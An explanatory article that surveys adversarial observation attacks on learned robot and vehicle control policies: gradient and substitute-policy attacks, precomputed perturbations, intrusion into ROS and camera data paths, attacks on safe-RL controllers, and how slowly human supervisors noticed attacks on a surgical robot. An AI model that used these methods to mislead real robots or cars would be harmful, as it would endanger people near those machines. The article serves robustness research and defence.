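# Relevance of norm-bounded observation attacks to deployed reinforcement learning systems

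## Learned control policies and attacks on what they observe

A norm-bounded observation attack changes the data a machine uses to choose its next action, while keeping the size of the change below a fixed mathematical limit. The attacker picks the change within that limit that does the most harm. Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, first on programs that play video games and later on simulated robots, and much of what they believe about the fragility of learned controllers rests on that work. Learned controllers now walk inspection robots through factories and steer cars through cities, where engineers usually worry about sensor errors, faked signals and tampered hardware. It is far from clear that a limit first written for video games captures any of these problems.

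### Policies, rewards and observations

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error instead of having a programmer write out its rules. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* describes how the company trained part of the walking controller for Spot, the four-legged robot it sells for industrial inspection. Training used more than a million simulations in which stair dimensions, rough ground and friction varied at random, a technique called domain randomization. At each step of a simulation, a neural network called the policy receives an observation (a list of numbers describing the robot's situation) and turns it into an action. A reward function then scores the result, giving more for following navigation commands and less for falling or bumping into things. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, though researchers usually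 discount later rewards slightly. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the average return.

A policy acts only on its observation, which can differ from the true state of the world. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. If the coordinates differ from the car's true position, a policy that leaves no margin for error may drive into a wall. The error in the coordinates does not itself move the car. A sequel from the same group, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), makes the same point about video games, where altering the picture does not move anything inside the game.

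Some policies take in raw sensor data, such as camera images or scans from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Others take in a short vector of quantities such as joint angles, body tilt and speed. Sensors measure some of these quantities directly, and the rest come from a state estimator, software that combines several readings into one estimate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) classifies the policies in its survey of real robots by whether they take in raw sensor data or such a vector. This difference strongly affects what an attack on the observation would require.

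### What the bound permits

A norm is a measure of the size of a vector. The usual choice in this literature, the ℓ∞ norm, is the size of the vector's largest entry. With a budget ε, the permitted observations around a correct observation s are

B(s) = { ŝ : ‖ŝ − s‖∞ ≤ ε }

The adversary may give the policy any ŝ in which each coordinate is within ε of its correct value. Mathematicians call the set of allowed ŝ a ball, although it is shaped like a box.

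Zhang and colleagues scale brightness to run from 0 to 1 and set ε to 1/255, one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, so a pixel of brightness 128 can change only to 127 or 129. But the limit applies to each pixel separately. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked policies that take in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. The adversary may shift each of these numbers up or down.

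Researchers apply the budget ε to normalised readings, typically readings divided by their standard deviation, so it must be converted to give the permitted error in a joint angle. If a knee angle has a standard deviation of 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) during training, a budget of 0.075 permits an error of 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. The policy may then receive any reading from 0.57 to 0.63 radians when the knee is at 0.60. If the robot's forward speed has a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, the same budget permits an error of 0.15 metres per second. The budget therefore has no physical unit, and the error it permits depends on how much each quantity varied in training. Zhang and colleagues used budgets from 0.05 to 0.2 on simulated bodies with legs and up to 1.5 on Reacher, a simple jointed arm.

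The ℓ1 norm limits the total size of the changes across all pixels, so an adversary can make large changes to just a few. When Huang and colleagues tried this on the game of Pong, the best perturbation added a false ball below the real one.

To find the most harmful point in the box, an attacker usually follows gradients. With white-box access, meaning access to the policy's full parameters, the attacker can calculate which direction to shift each number in the observation to weaken the policy's preference for the action it was about to take. The fast gradient sign method, which Huang and colleagues borrowed from research on image classifiers, shifts every number by the full ε in its harmful direction in one step. This is provably the worst perturbation in the box for a function that is just a weighted sum of its inputs, and neural networks behave enough like such functions over short distances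 for the method to work. Invisible changes can do visible harm because the tiny effects of all 28,224 shifts add up, whereas the effects of random shifts of the same size largely cancel. Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and pulling back any number that has moved outside the box.

In the black-box setting, an attacker who lacks the victim's parameters can compute perturbations on a substitute policy that has learned the same task. Huang and colleagues found that these perturbations still lowered scores considerably in most games, though by less than attacks that used the parameters. The attack in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues does not use the victim's gradients. Its adversary is a second neural network, which learns by reinforcement learning and earns a point whenever the victim loses one. This attack made Ant, a simulated four-legged body,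 walk away from its goal, whereas earlier attacks had brought it to a halt.

The work began with Atari games. Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four of them and found that a perturbation budget of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more, although storing the image in 8-bit format erases a change that small. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that timing matters, since a wrong move in Pong does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle. By attacking only when the policy strongly preferred one action, they did as much damage across five games as an attack on every frame, with a quarter as many perturbations. They also used planned series of perturbations to lure agents to chosen states, and succeeded more than 70% of the time. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*,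 compared crafted perturbations with random noise and tried retraining the policy on perturbed frames as a defence. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this defence under a stronger attack in 2020, the retrained Pong policy lost 21–0, the same score as an undefended one. They concluded that the field had borrowed its defences from image classification without a theory of sequential decisions under attack, and they set out to develop one.

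### The adversary as part of the model

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and the probabilities p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP, adds an adversary ν and a set B(s) for every state s. At each step, the adversary shows the policy ν(s), which may be any member of B(s), instead of the true state s. The policy draws its action a from π(·|ν(s)), but the environment still moves from s to the next state according to p(s′|s, a). In Pong, for example, a false observation can send the paddle the wrong way without changing where the ball is.

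The SA-MDP adversary cannot push the robot, change the floor's friction or interfere with the motors; other models cover changes in the physics. Its perturbations also differ from ordinary sensor noise, which follows fixed probabilities, because ν always chooses the member of B(s) that most reduces the policy's long-run return. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged body, a standard policy earned an average return of 3,168 undisturbed and 2,915 when Zhang and colleagues perturbed its observations at random within the budget. Under their strongest attack, with the same budget, it earned 734. The SA-MDP is about this last kind of perturbation, even where Zhang and colleagues describe its practical meaning as worst-case measurement noise.

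In the general model, B(s) can be any set of states near s. Zhang and colleagues chose the box for their experiments. They also prove that an SA-MDP does not always have an optimal policy.

Observation attacks can work even against policies that don't use a neural network. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues computed the exact optimal policy, as a table, for a small grid with a target and some traps. When an adversary misreported the agent's position by one cell, the agent repeatedly walked into a trap. A policy that is optimal when the agent is sure of its position can be terrible when it is not, and making a network smoother cannot fix that.

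### Training against the worst case

The remedy in the 2020 paper is a penalty. For each state that the policy visits in training, the algorithm looks for the observation in B(s) at which the policy's distribution over actions differs most from its distribution at s, and adds the difference to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

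D measures how far apart two distributions are, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. For a policy that outputs an average motor command with random spread around it, D reduces to the squared difference between the two average commands, relative to the spread. For an Atari policy, which chooses among a few buttons, the penalty takes effect when another button comes close to overtaking the preferred one anywhere in the box. Zhang and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem showing that the return a policy can lose to the adversary is at most a constant times the largest difference between the two distributions.

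The penalty buys consistency. Whether the action was any good to begin with is a matter for the ordinary loss.

Finding the exact maximum over the box is hard, so Zhang and colleagues either search for it with noisy gradient steps or compute an upper bound on how much the network's output can change within the box. This bound can also serve as a certificate, a guarantee about the policy's behaviour for every perturbation within the budget.

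The method worked against the attacks it was designed for. The standard Pong policy fell from a perfect +21 to −21 under attack, while the regularised one stayed at +21. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body with 376 numbers in its observation, the standard policy dropped from 5,271 to 884 and the regularised one from 6,624 to 6,074. The method worked less well on Hopper, where the regularised policy still lost more than half its return, though its 1,403 under attack was higher than the standard policy's 734.

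Another defence is to train the policy while an adversary perturbs its observations. Crude versions of this performed badly. A Hopper policy that was attacked during half its training steps earned a return of only 174, even with no attack after training. The 2021 paper improves on this by alternating between training the policy and training the adversary, and by giving the policy a memory of past observations. The term "state-adversarial training" covers both the penalty and training against an adversary, since both prepare the policy for the worst perturbation within a stated budget.

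### Where learned policies are at work

Reinforcement learning has gone furthest into products in the control of walking robots. The Swiss company ANYbotics launched a four-legged inspection robot in 2019 that fell short of its performance requirements, and the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum* reports that deep reinforcement learning solved the problem. ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* describes training the walking controller entirely in simulation, testing it on the physical robot and then rolling it out to the fleet. ANYbotics' Fankhauser says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *From Robot to Colleague* that an hour of training, with thousands of simulated robots in parallel, is enough to teach a gait. Boston Dynamics' Spot robots have run a learned policy at customer sites since software version 4.0, and the company has since credited reinforcement learning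 with everyday gains in reliability.

Learned policies have since spread to humanoid robots. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the Californian company Figure, presents a walking policy that went from simulation to the robot without further tuning. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (2026) describes a robot that works for the logistics company GXO and the manufacturer Schaeffler. Its maker, Agility Robotics, used NVIDIA's simulators to train the model that controls its body. For drones, Tang and colleagues point to champion-level racing, an achievement that is not yet a product.

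Reinforcement learning has advanced fastest in cars, and the 2024 assessment by Tang and colleagues, that its use for city driving had not got beyond simulation and confined field tests, is out of date. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the company's robotaxi driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, after years of relying heavily on recordings of human drivers. The Chinese supplier Momenta has publicly made the same move. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Six major carmakers signed up to Momenta technology* (2025) records that in April 2025 Momenta's production system learned by imitation, and that a version based on reinforcement learning was due later that year. Momenta then announced that version for a Buick saloon, and has since put a successor, trained in a learned simulation of traffic, into mass production (Momenta, 2026).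 More than 800,000 cars carry the company's systems, but that figure includes the older generations.

Tesla trains its supervised driving system with both imitation and reinforcement learning. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, describes the core of the system as a network that learns to imitate good human driving. The April 2026 release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) include an upgrade to the reinforcement learning stage of the system's training.

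Imitation still dominates some tasks. Figure's robots may walk by reinforcement learning, but they rely on a dataset of human behaviour for housework. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports, from the company's figures, that the robots completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes with the dataset, and that a model without it completed 9%. An observation attack can target any network that turns observations into actions, however the network was trained. But the SA-MDP experiments tested policies that learned from reward, and their results may not carry over to policies that learned by imitation.

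### Where the policy sits

In a modular pipeline, separate programs handle perception, planning and control. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company's early cars had one learned model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to tell when a light turned green. Such a system can have learned perception but no learned policy, if people write the planning rules by hand. If there is a learned policy, its inputs are the outputs that the perception software and the state estimator compute from sensor data. There may also be other software between the policy and the motors. On the Spot robot, the learned policy works through a model predictive controller, which uses a physical model of the robot to predict its motion over a short period and choose among possible movements. Research code can bypass that controller. The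 policies in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) did so and drove the robot at over 5.2 metres per second, more than three times the top speed of its default controller.

An end-to-end system uses one network to turn raw sensor data into driving commands. Tesla, which relies mainly on eight cameras, replaced its hand-written code with such a system, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo has partly adopted this design. Its model passes learned numerical representations from one component to the next, but it also outputs explicit objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory before the car follows it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Thirumalai defends this caution by saying that even the best models hallucinate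 and a car has no refresh button.

The form an observation attack must take depends on the system's layout. In an end-to-end system, the policy observes the camera's pixels, so the bound ε applies to the image itself. In a modular robot, the policy may instead receive a joint angle and an estimated speed. To shift that speed by exactly the worst amount within ε, an attacker must either write to the robot's internal data or find a physical signal that produces the shift after the estimator has processed it. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) place small adversarial perturbations in the perception layer, alongside jamming and spoofing (a false physical signal that the sensor accepts as real), and warn that errors there spread to everything downstream. But an estimator may average a disturbance away, and a check on the proposed trajectory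 may catch a bad action before the robot carries it out. The standard robot experiments include neither safeguard, because the adversary edits the policy's input vector directly and the simulator carries out whatever the policy decides.

The question is therefore whether norm-bounded perturbations represent any risk to deployed policies. On one view, they model an intruder who has gained access to the data path between sensor and policy and keeps each change small to avoid detection. On another, they model the worst error that uncompromised sensors could produce within their tolerances. On a third, they model no real threat, because anyone who wants to mislead a robot will fake its signals or alter its surroundings and has no reason to stay within the bound.

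## The view that bounded attacks describe an intruder in the data path

The adversary in an SA-MDP can only change the observation before it reaches the policy. An intruder who controls the camera driver, the network link or the perception software can do this. On this view, the budget ε represents the intruder's caution, since a large change might alert a person or an anomaly detector (software that flags observations inconsistent with expected values or recent history).

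Critics doubt that an intruder would get into the data path. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) dismisses such attacks as impractical because they require direct access to the agent's perception modules. In the early attacks, the attacker also had to alter the observation at every step, know the policy or have a good substitute for it, and compute each change before the next observation arrived. Researchers who take this threat seriously reply that robots are often easy to break into, and that work since 2017 has greatly reduced the other requirements.

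### Getting into the data path

Many research robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which passes camera frames, joint angles and motor commands between a robot's programs as messages. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018), in *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, searched the entire IPv4 address space and found robots whose sensors and motors anyone could reach. With the consent of a research group at a US university, they read images from its robot and moved it. *Can ROS be used securely in industry?* (2020) describes a security test of an industrial set-up in which testers placed their own machine between two computers on the control network and gained full control over the messages. The newer ROS 2 can authenticate and encrypt messages, but according to *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on robots that run on language models, most deployments still do neither. A compromised program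 on such a robot, or anyone on its network, can publish false messages.

Commercial walking robots have similar weaknesses. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that the wireless set-up of the Unitree G1 humanoid could give an intruder full control of its operating system. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) adds that a flaw of this kind might spread from one Unitree robot to others nearby. *SoK* (2025), a review of humanoid security, reports that SoftBank's Pepper robot sent its camera images unencrypted. The same review describes a result much closer to the SA-MDP, in which small, time-correlated errors in an inertial sensor's readings made the four-legged ANYmal C fall in 87% of trials. Otherwise, the researchers who broke into robots did not then perturb a policy's observations, and most work on perturbing policies started with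 the necessary access.

*ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (Jha, Cui and colleagues, 2020) makes the fullest argument that an intruder could gain access to a car's observations. Camera images are so large, and the car needs them so quickly, that the link from an automotive camera may carry them without encryption or any check that they are genuine. Many commercial products do encrypt the channel that carries steering and braking commands. An intruder who can reach those commands has little need to tamper with observations. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) tested both kinds of attack with full access to a small robot car. Replacing the steering output turned the wheels further off course than perturbing the camera image did (0.72 against 0.42 on the paper's scale), and it added only 2% to the processing time.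 The limit on the image perturbations was large, at about 57 of 255 brightness levels, but the search took too few steps to come near the worst perturbation allowed. The intruder view is therefore most convincing where the command channel is better protected than the sensor channel.

Jha and colleagues also tested whether small changes still have an effect after the rest of the software has processed them. They attacked Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in simulation. Apollo draws a box around each detected object and tracks the boxes with a Kalman filter, which combines noisy measurements over time to estimate position and speed. The filter is designed for box errors that average out to zero. The attack altered the camera image so that the boxes moved consistently in one direction, while keeping each error within one standard deviation of the noise the filter is designed to handle. The filter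 then produced wrong estimates of where a pedestrian or another car was heading. The attack needed 14 consecutive frames for a pedestrian and 48 for a vehicle, and it caused accidents in 299 of 568 runs. Wrong path estimates for randomly chosen objects at random times caused no accidents. Apollo is a modular pipeline rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the result gives less reason to expect that a state estimator will average an attack away. Jha and colleagues studied what an intruder with the source code and the live camera feed could do, and did not address how likely such an intruder is.

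An attacker may be able to alter the images a system receives without breaking into its software. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, put a small computer between a USB camera and an object detector. It added one fixed pattern to every image, changing no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels. They computed the pattern on video from one map of a driving simulator, where it made the detector report an average of 346 objects per image. On six other maps, the average ranged from 25 to 100. They point out that a deployed machine's operating system may be well protected while its sensors are exposed, and that a dishonest manufacturer could build the perturbation into the camera. The target was again a detector, but *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that an attacker who corrupts perception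 in an end-to-end system may not need to touch the policy.

### Computing the changes in time

An Atari game shows 60 frames a second, which leaves an attacker about 16 milliseconds per frame after the policy has run. The fast gradient sign method needs only about 2 milliseconds. But the policy takes in four frames at once, so an attacker who computes a perturbation for all four must alter frames that the agent has already stored, and an attacker who can change the agent's memory has little need for subtle perturbations.

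Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, avoided this problem by computing the perturbation in advance. Their attacker has a copy of the policy and records the states of one game. The attacker keeps the states in which the choice of action matters most, then searches for a single perturbation that changes the chosen action in at least 95% of them. For Pong, the search took between 11 seconds and a little over two minutes. During play, the attacker adds the same perturbation to each observation, which takes 0.027 milliseconds. Tekgul and colleagues tested the attack on three games, with policies from three training algorithms for each. At a budget of 0.01, about two and a half brightness levels, the attack wiped out the performance of every policy but one.

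The method worked less well on simulated bodies. The attacker needed a budget of about 0.2 to do serious harm to the two-legged Walker2d and Humanoid. For a knee angle with a standard deviation of 0.4 radians, this permits an error of 4.6 degrees. Tekgul and colleagues attribute the difference to their attack, which lowered the policy's value estimate without necessarily changing its action. An attack with a better objective might need a smaller budget, but they did not test one.

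Precomputation matters even more when the attack runs on the robot's own hardware. When Nguyen and colleagues ran an iterative search on their car's processor, processing time per frame rose by 3,360% and the frame rate fell by 68.5%. Such a slowdown would very likely be noticed, though an intruder with a fast connection could run the search on another machine.

The attacker does not need to alter every observation either. Lin and colleagues showed that a quarter of the perturbations could do the same damage, and the attack on Apollo was over within 48 frames. With a set of precomputed changes, an attacker can also control a robot as well as make it fail. *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) describes a person steering a robot in real time by switching between patches inserted into its camera stream, which worked in manipulation, aerial delivery and ground navigation. The digital patches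 were visible patterns covering part of the image, so the attack does not fit the usual ℓ∞ budget, and preparing them required full knowledge of the policy.

### Attacking an unfamiliar policy

The substitute policies that Huang and colleagues used worked even when they were trained with a different algorithm than the victim. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) suggests that a rough substitute may be enough. In this attack, the attacker sends a learned traffic-light controller false reports of up to ten vehicles on its own approach to a junction. Across five independently trained controllers, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, with most of the delay on other roads. An attacker who could see only its own approach did nearly as well as one who could see the whole junction, because it needed to know only which way to push the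 controller. However, false vehicles are not small perturbations. Even under attack, the average wait was also far shorter than the 38.9 seconds under fixed-timer lights.

The next step was to attack policies whose training is meant to keep them safe. Safe reinforcement learning gives the policy a cost as well as a reward, for instance one point of cost for every moment above a speed limit, and looks for the policy π that solves

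maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost and d the permitted cost. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, prove that if breaking the limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy uses up its whole allowance d. It operates right at the edge of what is safe, so a slight push can take it over. One of their attacks actually tries to increase the reward. The policy then drives too fast, say, and an operator who watches only its performance on the task sees nothing wrong. To compute these attacks, however, Liu and colleagues used the victim's critics, the networks that estimate its future reward and cost.

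Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, do without any such access. In their simulations, the attacker's only information about the victim is 20 recorded demonstrations of safe behaviour, which list what the policy observed, what it did and what it observed next. The attacker also needs an environment with the same task in which to train. From these it builds three models. One, f, predicts the next observation from the current observation and an action. Another, π̂, is a substitute policy. The last is a score, ĉ, which learns to tell the states in the safe recordings from the states that the attacker's own learner visits, and serves as a rough measure of danger. At each step, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

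maximise ĉ( f( o, π̂(o + δ) ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The substitute chooses an action from the false observation o + δ. The model f predicts where that action leads from the true observation o, and ĉ estimates how dangerous the result is. The attacker then passes the false observation to the real policy, which may well choose the same action.

Fan and colleagues tested this in five simulated environments: two tasks for cars, two for drones and one map for a driving policy. In one task, the simulated car almost never left its corridor or broke its speed limit when undisturbed, but it did one or the other in 257 of 300 steps under the largest budget. The attack affected the driving policy much less. That policy exceeded the speed limit for about 12 steps in runs of up to 1,001, and its reward barely changed. The attack did more harm than random changes in 12 of the 15 combinations of environment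 and budget. It worked about as well with recordings of a different policy doing the same task as with recordings of the victim, so keeping a deployed robot's own logs secret may offer little protection. State-adversarial training reduced the harm but somewhat worsened ordinary performance.

They then attacked a small wheeled robot that drove around an indoor track using a policy trained on the robot itself. In some runs the attacker had access to the victim's own gradients, and in others only to the substitute's.

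| Gradients available to the attacker | Budget ε | Runs that left the track | Same, under random changes of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's | 0.2 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| The victim's | 0.1 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The substitute's only | 0.1 | 17 of 19 | 0 of 5 |

The runs with the substitute are the better evidence of what a realistic intruder could do. They also show the value of the danger score. Two older attacks used the same substitute but were designed only to change its action, and they drove the robot off the track in 10 of 25 runs.

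The robot test still assumes a great deal of access. A separate network compresses each camera image into 128 numbers, and the policy receives these instead of pixels, along with the robot's measured speed and turning rate. Fan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already compromised the perception pipeline, so they perturbed the compressed observation directly and did not try to spoof the camera. An intruder on the camera cable would first have to find an image that the network compresses into the required numbers. Such an image might look nothing like the track, or might not exist. The policy and the attack also ran on the same workstation, so the experiment did not test whether an intruder could intercept the policy's inputs.

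### Surgery over a network

Remote surgery gives an intruder a more natural point of entry, because the video from the operating table crosses a network to reach the surgeon. No hospital yet uses learned policies for remote surgery, but *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of policy on a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. In one task the robot removed a piece of foam from artificial flesh, and in the other it pushed a needle through an artificial wound. The policies learned by imitation, from 80 demonstrations of the first task and 100 of the second. The study is therefore direct evidence about the video stream as a point of entry, but only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

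In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker could alter the video stream and had full knowledge of the policy. Across 620 physical trials, they report that the attack cut the average success rate by 61 percentage points, from about 72% to about 11%. Random noise reduced it only to 67%.

The average covers three attacks, two of which are norm-bounded. The more harmful of these two runs an iterative search on each frame. When the aim was only to disrupt the task, it reduced success to zero for every policy, but it took from 0.08 to about 5 seconds per frame. The other bounded attack applies a fixed, precomputed perturbation. It took 0.1 milliseconds but left success at 28%, and it transferred poorly to another policy or task. The third attack changes the image in ways that resemble a shift in lighting. It was as harmful as the search and took at most 20 milliseconds, but only because Jin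 and colleagues had dropped the limit on each pixel. They tried image compression and adversarial training as defences, and neither stopped it.

Jin and colleagues tested how soon a supervisor would notice the attacks by showing recordings of the foam task to nine students from their laboratory, who pressed a key when something seemed wrong. On average, the students took 1.8 seconds to notice the iterative search, which visibly slowed the video, 5.2 seconds to notice the lighting attack and 6.3 seconds to notice the fixed perturbation. By then the gripper had strayed between 12 and 43 millimetres from its proper path. With the lighting attack and the fixed perturbation, the students tended to press the key only after the gripper had drifted away or missed its grasp, so the robot's movements probably alerted them, not the altered picture. The test was informal, and a surgeon might react sooner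 than a student, or later if not told to expect trouble.

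## The view that the bound describes worst-case sensor error

A policy can receive a false observation without any intruder, because sensors have tolerances and state estimators make mistakes. On this view, B(s) is the set of errors that working equipment may produce in state s, and the adversary is a way of searching that set for the errors the policy handles worst. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the SA-MDP, give "bounded sensor measurement errors" as their example of B(s). They also mention attacks by an intruder as a use for their method, so their paper supports both readings.

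If the real errors never leave B(s), then for any given policy

average return under real errors ≥ average return under the worst adversary in B(s)

An engineer who can work out the right-hand side of the inequality doesn't need to know what causes the errors or how often each one occurs. The inequality covers both a constant offset and a slow drift, as long as they stay within the limit. Zhang and colleagues analyse only adversaries whose perturbations depend on the current state alone, but if the policy has no memory, an adversary that also used past states could do no better. Choosing the perturbations is then a Markov decision problem, which has an optimal solution that depends only on the current state.

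In practice nobody can compute the right-hand side for a complex robot. An attack gives an estimate of it, which may be far too high. Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks with the same budget on the standard Hopper policy, and these cut its return to 1,799, 1,505, 779 and 734. Testing with only the weakest attack would have overestimated the policy's worst-case return by more than 1,000.

A more basic objection is that sensor errors are not chosen to make the policy fail. Random errors within the same budget did Hopper little harm. Suppose an attack works only when all 11 of Hopper's readings err in particular directions. Independent random errors will match it at about one step in 2,048, and at ten steps in a row about once in 10³³ tries. Defenders of the view can reply that real errors are not independent, because the jolt that tips a robot also disrupts its estimator. The remaining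 question is whether errors of a realistic size and pattern can make a good policy fail.

### Three degrees of orientation error

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on ANYmal by attacking a walking policy used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. The policy had been trained on noisy observations and rough terrain, and it rarely failed in the field.

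Shi and colleagues based the adversary's limits on experience with the robot. They did not let it alter the joint angles, because modern joint encoders have negligible errors. But the estimator must infer orientation from a noisy inertial sensor and an imperfect model of the robot. When they compared the estimator with a motion-capture system as the robot crossed a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3°. Errors tend to be larger on uneven or slippery ground. They therefore let the adversary misreport roll, pitch and yaw by up to ±3°.

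They also limited the error's change in each 0.02-second control step to a tenth of its maximum. At 0.3° per step, the error takes 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3° and 0.4 seconds to swing from one extreme to the other. A training penalty also smoothed the adversary's output. Without it, the adversary learned to jump between the extremes, which real estimator errors seldom do.

The adversary was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to make the robot fall. It controlled the orientation error and the speed commands the robot was trying to follow (up to 0.5 metres per second forwards or sideways, and 0.5 radians per second of turning). In simulation it could also push each foot with a force of up to 15 newtons. Shi and colleagues could not reproduce these pushes accurately on the physical robot, so the adversary in the physical test used only commands and orientation errors.

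With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and in reality. (The researchers stopped the physical run just before the fall to protect the hardware.) When they scaled the errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up in both. The agreement suggests that the weakness found in simulation was real. However, the 2° test only scaled down an attack that the adversary had learned at 3°, and an adversary trained at 2° might have found one that worked.

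The estimator's ordinary error on an easy floor had thus nearly reached the size at which the policy could fail. But orientation errors alone did not topple the robot. Shi and colleagues trained separate adversaries for each combination of channels:

| What the adversary controlled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|
| Orientation errors only | No |
| Commands only | No |
| Pushes only | No |
| Any two of these | Yes |
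| All three | Yes |

Observation error was not sufficient for a fall, and it was not necessary either, because commands and pushes together made the robot fall even when its observations were correct. Shi and colleagues argue that combinations are the realistic case because a well-developed controller usually fails from several causes at once. That is a good argument for their test, but it counts against the SA-MDP as a model of sensor risk. An SA-MDP adversary controls only observations, so the policy would have passed an SA-MDP test with these limits and this search method.

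The SA-MDP adversary also tries to minimise the policy's own reward, a goal that would likewise have failed to find the fall. When Shi and colleagues gave their adversary that goal, it made the robot follow commands badly and strain its motors, but did not knock it over. The adversary that did make the robot fall lost a point for every moment the robot stayed up, and earned extra reward for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints.

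### Attacks as a test instrument

Even if the observation box is a poor model of sensors, an adversary can find failures that ordinary tests miss. Shi and colleagues showed this with a simpler walking policy in simulation, by pushing the robot's body rather than altering its observations. They commanded the robot to walk forwards at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground and applied horizontal forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests used the same range of force: a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, pushes of maximum force in random directions, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of the four caused a fall in 1,000 trials, whereas the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

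With no falls in 1,000 trials, one can be 95% confident that the chance of a fall in such a trial is below about 0.3%. This indicates how often random pushes of this kind will topple the robot, but it does not show whether some sequence of pushes can. The comparison is also a little unfair to the standard tests, because the adversary could change its force at every control step.

Shi and colleagues removed some of that advantage in a contest between an adversary and human volunteers. They invited 100 people with a background in robotics to topple a robot running the same policy, using joysticks that pushed its body and altered its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded, averaging 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. The adversary, which could act only five times a second and could not read the joints, averaged 1.38 seconds.

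Developers often look for weaknesses in much the same way as the volunteers, by pushing the robot and adding noise to see what happens. A policy trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons could withstand larger forces than one trained without pushes, but a learned adversary still defeated it. In simulation, the same method also toppled a Unitree A1 robot under a model predictive controller, so the weakness is not confined to neural networks.

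Training can use the weaknesses an adversary finds to make a policy more robust. Shi and colleagues continued training the ANYmal policy in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. New adversaries then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The physical robot also withstood these attacks while an operator pushed it. It kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original policy soon lost it. The average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on each of four kinds of terrain. The adversary in this training also pushed the feet to imitate stumbles and slips, so training on orientation errors may explain only part of the improvement.

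A policy that withstands a new attack may still be unsafe. In another experiment, a policy that had learned to resist pushes to one side still failed when pushed to the other, and needed a second round of training. Each run of the adversary tends to settle on one way of making the robot fail. Shi and colleagues changed the adversary's reward and also found sequences that made the body strike a front leg and others that overloaded a knee motor, but they had no guarantee of finding every weakness.

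For an engineer, the most useful result of such a test may be the smallest budget at which the policy fails. Shi and colleagues measured this for pushes by reducing the permitted force until the robot survived. Applying the same procedure to observations gives a budget that the engineer can compare with the sensor's measured error, without having to guess ε beforehand. By that comparison, the original ANYmal policy had almost no margin, at least when it was also receiving hostile commands.

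### Converting a benchmark budget into degrees

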